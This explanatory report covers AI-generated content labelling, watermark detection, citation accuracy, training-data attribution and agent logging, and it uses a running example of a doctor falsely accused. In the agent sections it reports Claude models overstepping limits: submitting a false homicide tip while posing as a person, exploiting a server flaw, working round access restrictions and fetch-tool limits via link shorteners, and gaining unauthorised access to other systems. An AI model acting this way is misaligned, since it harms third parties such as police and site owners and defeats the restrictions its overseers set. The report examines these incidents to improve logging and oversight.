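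Even a journalist with access would learn only about Claude. To cover other companies' models, the journalist would have to query each company's detector, which also increases the chance of a false alarm. Suppose each of the 95 organisations on the European Commission's list of signatories to the providers' part of the code had an independent detector. If each detector wrongly flagged one in 32,000 human-written texts, a human-written text would have about a 1 in 340 chance of setting off at least one.

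Bontcheva and colleagues give signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. One option is a "signpost", a public mark in the content that shows which detector to use. This would avoid most unnecessary tests, but only when the signpost survives.

### Detectors that look for traces

A detector without a key has to judge from the content alone. Many early text detectors measured perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text easy to predict:

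perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of tokens and P is the probability the model assigns to each one. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Generated text tends to have low perplexity because models usually produce likely words. Other detectors are trained on examples of human and machine writing, and may learn to recognise patterns such as frequent use of the word "quietly".

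Some people also write predictably, especially in a second language. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-generated, and 98% were flagged by at least one detector. The same detectors were nearly always right about 88 essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average share wrongly flagged fell to about 12%.

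Schools and universities have had to decide how much to trust these scores. In 2023, Vanderbilt University in the United States switched off a detector made by the company Turnitin, which had claimed a false positive rate of 1%. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before and calculated that, at that rate, about 750 would have been wrongly flagged. OpenAI withdrew its own detector the same year because of low accuracy. In OpenAI's tests, it had caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text.

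Detectors have improved, and the claim that none of them work is out of date. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that the commercial detector Pangram wrongly flagged almost no medium-length or long human passages, while an older open-source detector performed badly. But even when the average error rate is low, the rates for different groups can differ widely. Suppose a university has 10,000 honest students, of whom 1,000 write in a second language. A detector that wrongly flags 8% of those 1,000 and 0.2% of the others has an overall error rate of about 1%. It would flag 80 second-language writers and 18 others, so a tenth of the students would receive about four-fifths of the false accusations.

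Race may also affect which students are wrongly accused of using AI. *The Dawn of the AI Era* (Common Sense Media, 2024) surveyed teenagers and found that 20% of Black respondents said a teacher had wrongly flagged their work as AI-generated, compared with 7% of white and 10% of Latino respondents. These figures are self-reported and do not show whether detection software or teachers' own suspicions caused the gap.

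Anyone with the right software can check a signed record, but a score of "87% AI" also gives a wrongly accused student no specific fact to disprove. Dated drafts or a conversation about the essay would be better evidence for both sides. Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider detectors that work without marks mature enough to meet the AI Act's standards, so the code makes them optional and lets companies share the results only with verified experts.

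### Whether platforms keep and show the marks

Most people will never run a program to check content for marks, so they depend on social networks to read the marks and show a label. This can fail because the generator may not add a mark, the upload may strip it, or the platform may not recognise it.

Over three weeks in autumn 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube to test whether the platforms would label them. The platforms correctly labelled only 169 (33%).

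In March 2026, Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, but the results were inconsistent. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every item made with OpenAI's models. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some Meta AI images that Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised. Meta AI marks its images with a metadata field that IPTC defined. One likely explanation is that the other platforms did not read that field, in which case their users saw no label even though the images were marked.

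The complete success with OpenAI's content shows that labelling can be reliable when a platform and a generator support the same marks. How platforms would cope with deception remains untested by this result, since a fraudster who wants a fake video call or photograph to pass as real has a strong incentive to remove the marks first.

Detectors have had trouble too. In August 2026, ten days after the EU's marking rules took effect, Indicator reported that it had looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six and fooled five of them.

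### How labels change belief

Even an accurate label can mislead, because readers may take "made with AI" to mean "false". Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested this with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*. The label lowered people's ratings of the headlines' accuracy and their willingness to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Many participants seemed to assume that an AI had written the whole article without human supervision.

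Labels can help when the content is misleading. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, showed misleading AI-generated images to 7,579 Americans. Every label they tried reduced belief in the claim that came with the image, but labels that mentioned only the use of AI made little difference to whether people said they would engage with the post, for example by sharing it. To slow the spread of a fake, a platform may therefore need a label that warns about the content.

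Labels seem to affect arguments differently from headlines and pictures. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. Some participants were told that an AI had written the message, some that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Most believed the label they saw, but the messages were about equally persuasive in all three groups. The results may differ because readers can judge an argument by its reasons, while a headline gives them little to judge except its source, but none of the three experiments tested this explanation directly.

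Labelling some items may also change how people judge the items without a label. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues attached fact-checkers' warnings to some false headlines and found that people then rated the remaining false headlines as more accurate. Those warnings were about whether a headline was true, not where the content came from, so the result may not carry over fully to AI labels. If it does, a platform that labels a third of its AI-generated posts could make the other two-thirds look more authentic.

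Both effects could hurt Dr Tilbrook. If the hospital uses a chatbot to draft the statement clearing her and labels it as AI-generated, some neighbours will trust it less. The screenshot accusing her has no label, which some of them may take as a sign that it was written by a person who knew the facts.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union, California and China all have labelling laws, but they cover different content and ask different things of platforms.

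| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for marks from older systems) | 2 August 2026 (1 January 2027 for platforms) | 1 September 2025 |
| Hidden mark | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video | Metadata in generated files |
| Visible label | Deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest | Providers must offer users the option | Content that could confuse the public |
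| Platforms | The code encourages them to keep metadata | Must keep and show certain provenance data | Must look for marks and add labels |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers, which supply AI systems, to mark the systems' output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Deployers, which use the systems, must visibly label deepfakes, meaning images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

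Shortly before the rules took effect, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the deadline for adding machine-readable marks to 2 December 2026 for providers whose systems were already on the market before 2 August. That extension has ended, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

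The exceptions are broad. A newspaper does not have to label an AI-written article if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical need only a disclosure that does not spoil them. Another law firm, William Fry, explains that machine-readable marking is not required for grammar correction or translation, but is required for summaries and for paraphrases that change the meaning, style or structure. Anthropic therefore goes further than the law requires when it watermarks translations.

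Dr Tilbrook's former partner may not have to label his fake report, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The chatbot's provider would still have to mark the text if it is long enough.

The code of practice is voluntary. The European Commission has confirmed that companies can use it to demonstrate compliance, while those that choose another method must convince the authorities that their method is adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Commission's list does not include xAI, the maker of Grok, or the image company Midjourney, but the law applies to companies whether or not they sign.

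For visible labels, the code specifies an icon built around the letters "AI", which people must be able to notice without clicking. Audio needs a short spoken notice at the start or a recognisable sound. Bontcheva and colleagues state that the label is meant to indicate artificial origin, not trustworthiness. The icon alone cannot prevent the loss of belief that Altay and Gilardi measured, because it does not show whether the content is accurate. However, the code encourages deployers to state whether AI generated the content or only modified it, which might correct the assumption that no human was involved.

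From 2 December 2026, the regulation that changed the marking date also bans AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban extends to systems that can foreseeably be made to produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to providers whose generators have more than a million monthly users. They must place a hidden disclosure in images, audio and video, give users the option of adding a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The law does not cover text, so it would not have applied to the paragraph accusing Dr Tilbrook.

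A 2025 amendment moved the law's start from January to August 2026 and added duties for large platforms and camera makers. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must detect provenance data that follow recognised standards, let users see them and not knowingly strip them. These duties are a more direct response than the EU code to the failures that Indicator found. From 2028, camera makers must let users of new devices attach a provenance record to what they capture.

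China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) put the most responsibility on platforms. Providers must add visible labels to content that could confuse the public, and must add metadata to the file identifying the provider and the item. Platforms must then check each upload. If a platform finds the metadata, it labels the post as AI-generated. If it finds no metadata but the user declares that AI made the content, it labels the post as possibly AI-generated. If it finds neither metadata nor a declaration but detects other traces of AI, it labels the post as suspected AI-generated content.

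The "suspected" label makes it harder to avoid labelling by stripping metadata. But it relies on the kind of evidence that Bontcheva and colleagues considered too immature for the EU's requirements, and everyone who sees the post sees the label. If the detector makes the same errors as the detectors Liang and colleagues tested, people writing in a second language could have their own work labelled as suspected AI.

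## Tracing sources, training data and agents' actions

A watermark or a signed record can show Dr Tilbrook that a particular company's model wrote the paragraph about her guilty plea. But she would need citations to learn what the claim is based on, documentation of the training data to learn which documents led the model to it, and logs to learn who instructed the model.

### How a citation gets into an answer

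Without a search tool, a model may invent a reference. With retrieval, software numbers the fetched passages and puts them in the prompt, and the model writes a passage's number after each claim. The software then turns each number into a link, so the link leads to a page that the search found. In some other systems, the model answers first, and software then looks for pages that support each sentence.

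Suppose the hospital's chatbot states that Dr Tilbrook qualified in 2004 and cites a web page. The page may not exist, or it may give only her speciality. Or the page may give the right year, but the model learned the year in pretraining and added the citation afterwards.

Whether a cited source exists is the easiest of these to test, because software can open the link or look up the title. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, looked up the references in short papers that ChatGPT had written without searching the web. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025), in *AI Search Has A Citation Problem*, gave eight search chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link.

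Checking whether a citation supports a claim takes more work, because someone has to compare the claim with the cited page. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) uses two measures. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they follow. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. If an answer has four sentences, three with one citation each, and two of those citations fully support their sentences, precision is 67% and recall is 50%, because recall also counts the uncited sentence. A later test of medical answers, *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues, 2025), used a language model to compare each statement with its source.

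It is hardest to establish whether the model used the source it cites. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat et al., 2024) calls a citation unfaithful if the model reached the claim some other way and then found a source that matched it.

| Test | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? (Walters and Wilder) | ChatGPT without search | 55% of references invented with GPT-3.5, 18% with GPT-4 |
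| Does the source exist? (Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar) | Grok 3 with search | 154 of 200 links led to error pages |
| Does it support the claim? (Liu, Zhang and Liang) | Four search chatbots | 74.5% of citations did; 51.5% of sentences had full support |
| Does it support the claim? (Kevin Wu and colleagues) | GPT-4o with web search | About 30% of statements lacked support |
| Did the model use it? (Wallat and colleagues) | A system with retrieval | Up to 57% of citations were unfaithful |

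These systems date from 2023 to 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about products on sale in late 2026. Dead links will probably remain easier to prevent than citations that don't support the claim. A deployer can eliminate dead links by showing only pages that its software has just opened, but it has no equally simple way to filter out real pages that support a slightly different claim.

One way to test whether the chatbot used the page is to remove it and ask again. If the chatbot still answers 2004, it did not need the page. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2024) automates this by deleting different parts of the supplied text at random and estimating how much each part affects the probability of the answer. A few dozen deletions can be enough, but each one requires running the model again. The test also fails when two of the supplied pages give the year, because deleting either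 one changes nothing, even if the model relied on both.

A patient who only wants to check whether 2004 is right needs only a page that supports the claim. The hospital also needs to know whether the chatbot used its page to produce the answer. If the hospital finds that the year is wrong and corrects the page, a chatbot that was using the page will change its answer, but one that cited the page without using it may still give the old year.

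### Documenting data and components

Citations cover what the product looked up, but tracing what the model learned beforehand requires a record of its training data. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* that every data set come with written answers to standard questions about why its makers created it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and who maintains it.

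Such records are often missing or wrong. *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 1,800 text data sets. It found that more than 70% of licences were missing on popular download sites and that error rates there exceeded 50%. Developers often build new data sets from old ones, so a mistake in one record can pass into many others.

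Besides its training data, the hospital's chatbot might depend on a rented language model, a second model that searches the biographies, a software library that connects them, and a safety classifier from another supplier. If the chatbot gives the wrong year, any of these could be at fault. NIST attributes part of this value chain risk to the difficulty of training large models, which leads many products to reuse the same few. A flaw in one model can therefore appear in products that seem unrelated. Test data can also introduce errors, because a hospital may choose the worse model if the benchmark it uses to compare them has wrong labels.

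NIST suggests keeping an inventory of AI systems and a history of their tests. Each inventory entry would record the underlying model and its version, how the organisation accesses it, where the data came from, known faults, and who oversees the system. The inventory helps staff compare versions when a fault appears, though it does not find the fault by itself. For example, if a system starts giving patients the wrong year on Tuesday and the inventory shows that the supplier changed the model on Monday, staff can put the same question to the old version.

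NIST also lets organisations define exemptions for generative AI embedded in other software. This is practical because routine updates now add AI features to ordinary office programs. But it also leaves a gap in the systems a hospital is least likely to check, such as an appointment system that has begun to summarise patients' messages.

### The EU's public summary of training content

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. In the European Commission's 2025 template, providers name large public data sets, describe licensed and other private data in general terms, and state whether they used customers' data or AI-generated data. They must also list the top 10% of the web domains they collected from, ranked by the amount of content. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever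 is fewer. The duty also covers open-weight models. It has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply.

The summary is most useful to large publishers, who can find out whether a developer collected from their sites. It would help Dr Tilbrook much less. If the web page that wrongly named her as a defendant was on a small court-news site, that site may well fall outside the top 10%. Even if the site is listed, she will learn only that a developer copied something from it, not whether that included the page about her.

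Voluntary disclosure by AI companies remains limited. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores companies on how much they publish, found that the average fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The researchers changed the questions between the two editions, so part of the drop may reflect a harder test.

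### Searching the training text for matches

Someone with access to the training data can try to link an output to specific documents. The simplest method is to search the data for the same words that appear in the output.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. The software finds every stretch of an answer that appears word for word in the training text. It keeps the longest and most unusual stretches, fetches documents that contain them, and ranks those documents by how closely they match the whole conversation. It searches some 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds.

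The search is fast because it uses an index prepared in advance, which lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. To find a phrase, the software checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. A list of 4.6 trillion entries takes only about 42 steps. The main drawback is the storage required. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the index, reports seven bytes per token, so 4.6 trillion tokens need roughly 32 terabytes.

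If the model repeated the court-news site's mistake in the site's own words, the search would find the page. Gu notes that researchers have extracted training text from language models, so some passages are stored in the parameters. An exact match is good evidence of copying when the passage is long and unusual.

For the invented guilty plea, by contrast, the search might find "pleaded guilty in 2019 to" in hundreds of court reports and "Dr Joan Tilbrook" on the hospital's site, but no document with both. That would suggest the model had made up the claim, but it would not prove it, because a search for exact matches would miss a page that made the accusation in other words or another language. Two texts can also share a common phrase by chance, and *OLMoTrace* warns against reading a match as proof that the document caused the output.

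### Estimating a training example's influence

The direct test of cause would be to train the model again without the document and see whether the output changed. Nobody can afford to do that for each question about a large model, so researchers estimate the result with *influence functions*. The estimated influence of a training example z on an output y is

influence(z, y) = ∇log P(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log P(z)

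Here ∇log P(z) is the direction in which to adjust the parameters to make the training example z more likely, and ∇log P(y) is the same for the output y. H describes the curvature of the training error, or how quickly the error grows as the parameters move in each direction. The score is positive if both adjustments point the same way, meaning that training on z made y more likely, and negative if they point in opposite ways, meaning that it made y less likely.

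H has one entry for every pair of parameters, so for a model with 52 billion parameters it has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation of H to study models of up to that size. Computing ∇log P(z) for every training example also takes about as much work as training on all of them again, so they first selected likely candidates, partly by looking for similar words. This selection could exclude an influential document with different wording before it was scored.

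The researchers found that the most influential texts in a small model tended to share words with the output, but in the largest model they were often related only by theme, so matching words is not enough to find them. But the estimated influence of a sentence fell almost to zero when the researchers reversed the order of its key phrases, so these models were more sensitive to wording than a human reader would be.

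*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches. The researchers compressed the gradients so that they could search all 160 billion tokens of a training set for a model with 8 billion parameters. Their influence method was better at finding examples that changed the model's predictions, while an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Some influential examples did not contain the fact but had taught the model which names or kinds of answer were common.

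| | Matching text | Estimating influence |
|---|---|---|
| Finds | Documents that contain the same words | Documents that made the output more likely |
| Requires | The training text and an index | The training text and the model's parameters |
| Cost | Tens of terabytes of storage, then seconds per answer | Up to about a training run's worth of computing, or less with filtering or compression |
| Misses | Paraphrases, translations and general patterns | Small effects spread over many documents |
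| Does not establish | That the document affected the output | That the document states the claim |

An influence search for the guilty plea might return court reports about other doctors. Those reports could be what made "guilty" a likely next word, but Dr Tilbrook could not ask anyone to retract them. To get a false page corrected, she needs the keyword search. A developer deciding which data to remove before the next training run would learn more from the influence scores.

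Outsiders can seldom use either method on a leading model, because most developers publish neither their training text nor their parameters.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

When an AI agent acts on a website, the site's owner may need to know who or what was there. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of the pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled out a form indicating that it might have information about one of the murders. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) says the model posed as a person.

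Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the submission. The police only then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) adds that police officials then met representatives of the company.

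For almost twelve weeks, the police and Anthropic each had a record. The police had no reason to connect the tip with an AI company, and Anthropic had not yet made the connection, though it had the means to. The spam filter prevented any harm to the investigation, but it can't have identified the sender, or the police would have known before October.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the call to the police, sorts the company's cases into four groups. In these, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real site, worked round a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get round limits on its tool for fetching pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the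 real-world impact minimal. Most of the cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works round a restriction when it should stop.

An agent can also make its own actions harder to trace, as in the link-shortening cases. A log that recorded only the first address requested would show the shortening service but not the site Claude reached through it.

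*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), adds that access will stay cut until the company is confident it can control its agents, and that the cases came to light in a review that began in July.

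### Keeping logs and searching them

A useful log of an agent's work records the model and version, the instructions, each action with its time, target and result, and any human approval. An investigator can use these records to determine whether a person instructed the agent to send a false tip or the agent chose to send it, which the tip alone would not show.

Keeping a log doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the important entry. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests that a configuration mistake had left connected to the internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, which staff discovered in August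 while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is reassuring, though a Claude model was judging other Claude models and may miss some of the same problems they do. The fourth incident was discovered because the company was preparing to show its records to outsiders, which is a good argument for outside review even when the outsiders find nothing themselves.

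The law requires logs mainly for high-risk uses. Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The regulation that moved the deadline for marking content also postponed these duties, to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. A general web agent is not on the high-risk list, so even in Europe the logging duty would probably not have covered the false tip.

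### Identifying an agent to the sites it visits

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving agents identifiers, alongside logs and real-time monitoring, so that people dealing with an agent can tell it is one and trace it to someone responsible.

Programs identify themselves to websites with a short text called a user agent string, but any program can copy an ordinary browser's string. A cryptographic signature, like those on content credentials, is harder to fake. The agent signs each request, and the site checks the signature against the company's public key. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests this way in 2025. If Claude had signed its submission and the police site had checked the signature, the site could have rejected the tip or put Anthropic's name on it the same day.

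A signature of this kind identifies the company, which may have millions of users. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes credentials that also state who the agent is acting for and what that person has allowed it to do. A credential might let the agent read pages but not submit forms. Software outside the model should check these permissions, because Claude's persistence cases show that a model may work around a restriction it encounters.

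Identifiers work best for agents whose operators are willing to be found. A fraudster running an open-weight model can omit the signature, and the visit will look like it came from a person using a browser. Sites could refuse all unsigned visitors, but that would also shut out human visitors.

### Reporting incidents

A log helps people outside a company only if the company tells them what is in it. NIST's voluntary guidance suggests that organisations set up procedures for telling affected people about incidents, for example through public incident databases, and review afterwards how well the response worked.

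The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. Serious incidents include those that lead to death, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights. A false tip that ended up in a spam folder would probably not qualify. The threshold spares regulators trivial reports, but because it depends on the outcome, it can exclude dangerous behaviour that happened to cause no harm. On a site without a spam filter, the same behaviour could have led detectives to investigate an innocent person.

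Disclosure can also create risks. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its report and gave less detail than usual, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It had notified each agency involved and briefed the White House. Withholding details is a sensible way to protect a site with an unrepaired flaw, but the public must then rely on Anthropic's own judgement that the impact was minimal.

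### Privacy, trade secrets and anonymity

Logs detailed enough to explain an agent's actions also contain what people told it. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright lawsuit by the *New York Times* and others ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had deleted themselves. The order stopped applying to new conversations that September. The court later required OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Even without his name, the man who wrote to the hospital about his heart tablets might be recognisable from his story.

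A deployer can reduce the exposure by keeping full conversations for a short time and bare records of actions for longer. It can also give each agent session a random reference number. The police site would store the number, Anthropic would store the matching transcript, and nobody would connect the two without a complaint or a court order.

Outside researchers pose a similar problem because they need to study conversations that companies should not simply hand over. Anthropic has tried giving them access through a tool called Anthropic Insights. Each partner proposed research questions and a configuration for the tool, then tested that configuration on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, before it was used on any Claude user's data. Anthropic helped with the technical setup and checked for legal risks, but reports that it did not steer partners towards flattering findings.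 This protects users better than releasing the conversations would, though Anthropic still controls the tool and decides who may use it.

Developers also object that a detailed account of their training data would help competitors. NIST partly accepts this and asks organisations to balance documentation against the proprietary nature of training methods. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, arguing that the law would force it to give up trade secrets. As a compromise, the EU requires developers to publish a general summary and lets regulators request more information, which they must keep confidential.

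That arrangement still leaves Dr Tilbrook without an answer, but she doesn't need the whole data set to get one. A developer could run the search for her and report whether any training document accuses her of a crime. She would have to trust the reply unless a regulator could audit it. The developer would also need to limit searches so that a competitor could not use them to reconstruct the data.

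Anonymous speech is the hardest of the three to protect, because the speaker's safety may depend on leaving no trace. Police tip lines often accept anonymous tips for this reason, and the US Supreme Court held in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) that the Constitution protects anonymous political leaflets. If a tip site required everyone to identify themselves to keep out AI agents, it might also deter witnesses who fear the person they would report.

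*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for people to prove they are human without revealing who they are. A trusted body checks each person once and issues a single credential. The holder can then use cryptography to show a website that the credential is valid, without the website or the issuer learning who is visiting. A site that collects anonymous tips, for example, could accept them from human witnesses while blocking AI agents that have no credential. However, people could lend or sell their credentials to agents, and anyone the issuer refused would lose access to every site that required one. The tip site could reduce the second problem by accepting tips without a credential and checking them more carefully, though some false tips would get through.

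## Where the categories combine and mitigations conflict

When a lawyer files a brief that cites a case invented by a chatbot, the model has hallucinated and the lawyer has not looked the case up. Avoiding either error would have prevented the harm. Incidents like this are hard to place in a typology with one heading per risk, but more people have a chance to prevent them. Experiments have also found several mitigations that reduce one risk while making another worse.

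### Who gets hurt in reported incidents

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* gives the most detailed count of which failures occur with which victims. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University classified 499 incidents from two public databases, using categories adapted from earlier typologies. Two of them read every report. They allowed at most two harms and two kinds of victim per incident, but any number of failures.

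| Failure | Incidents | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 | Someone used AI to harm others |
| Problematic data collection and use | 86 | A developer took data without informed consent |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 | AI did work that people expected a human to do |
| Hallucination | 56 | The system stated a falsehood as fact |
| Failure to comply with contextual norms | 36 | The output did not meet users' expectations, for example because it was gibberish |
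| Poor quality training data | 25 | The data were biased, unbalanced or polluted |
| Improper use | 23 | Someone used AI for professional work and did not review it properly |
| Weakness against hostile prompts | 19 | A user provoked the system into misbehaving |
| Guardrail failure | 13 | A safety feature failed or created a new problem |
| Contested use | 7 | Nobody could tell whether AI was involved |

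Four rarer failures account for another 14 entries. The counts add up to 557, more than the 499 incidents, because one incident can have several failures. If every incident had at least one, at most 58 had two or more. That figure probably understates how often failures combine, since a short news report may mention only the most obvious cause.

The largest category matches what this report calls misuse. Undisclosed use is closer to a traceability problem. In one example, a publisher put AI art on a book cover without saying so. In another, people sent in so many machine-written stories that several magazines closed their submission pages. Those people may have meant no harm, but editors still had to sort through the stories.

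Hallucination was the most frequent source of harm to users. Most harm to third parties came from what other people did with the system, often making deepfakes. The researchers see an incentive problem, because the people who choose to use generative AI bear little of the risk, and the people who bear it can seek redress only slowly and indirectly.

An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds found instead that most incidents harmed the person using the system. The Carnegie Mellon team attributes the difference to generative AI itself. That may be right, but the earlier analysis used language models to classify incidents, so the method could account for some of the difference.

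None of these counts measures how common a failure is in daily life. Journalists like to cover deepfakes because they are easy to explain and often sensational. Companies have little reason to publicise a guardrail that failed in testing, and an employee who secretly uses a chatbot at work will try to avoid being reported. Harms that build up slowly, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking, have no single event to report. The researchers also assumed the worst when a report left the outcome unclear. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as if the advice had been wrong.

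### What the public notices

Some of the same researchers later asked which of these failures ordinary people know about. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States about a fictional chatbot called Waso. Each participant read one of 24 short scenarios, most of them based on real incidents. Half saw only the beginning, such as a person asking Waso for nut-free recipes, and had to say what might go wrong. The other half also read what went wrong, such as Waso giving the person a recipe containing nuts.

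About 27% of answers from respondents who had to think of a failure themselves mentioned hallucination, and 28% mentioned poor output, such as robotic prose. Very few mentioned malicious use or how developers collect data, the two most common failures in the incident study, so people seem to notice the failures they can see on the screen.

However, participants who read the full scenarios rated failures caused by malicious or careless users as more likely than other kinds. Everyone who read about students generating their essays with Waso called it very likely, while only one person said so of a scenario in which Waso replied with gibberish. People seem to recognise misuse when someone describes it, but do not think of it when they use a chatbot.

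The survey's design may have contributed to this. Most scenarios asked participants to imagine themselves as the user, and few people picture themselves doing harm. The sample was also unusual, since 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults in a Pew Research Center survey. People who used no generative AI mentioned data collection more often, perhaps because it was one of their reasons for avoiding the technology.

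Among participants, 49% said governments and regulators should deal with the harms, 47% named AI companies and only 12% named users. Courts, however, have held lawyers responsible for their own use of AI.

### Four cases that did not exist

In April 2025, the city of Cleveland asked a federal court to dismiss a security company's lawsuit. The company's lawyer, Arleesha Wilson, opposed the request with a brief she had drafted using AI. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes what followed.

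About two weeks after Wilson filed the brief, the city told the court that four of the cases in it did not exist and that some quotations were not in the opinions she cited. The court searched for the four cases with standard legal research tools and found none of them. It gave her until September to produce them or explain why she couldn't. She sent 1,395 pages of case law that included none of the four. At a hearing she offered three other cases with different dates, courts or names. She did not confirm that she had used AI, or acknowledge that she could not find the cases, until the judge asked whether she had used it.

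In October 2025, the court ordered her to pay $7,500. It also found that she had misrepresented the significance of seven other cases in the brief. On 24 November 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely, both for the invented cases and for neglecting other clients, including a couple who won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her as a result.

At almost every step, one measure would have stopped the harm from going further:

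| Step | What happened | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A lawyer had an AI tool draft a legal argument | Writing the argument without AI; supplying real opinions would have lowered the risk |
| Draft | The tool cited four cases that did not exist | Software that looks up each case and deletes any it cannot find |
| Review | The four cases stayed in the brief | A person looking up each case |
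| Filing | The brief reached the court and the city | An automatic check of citations when a lawyer files |
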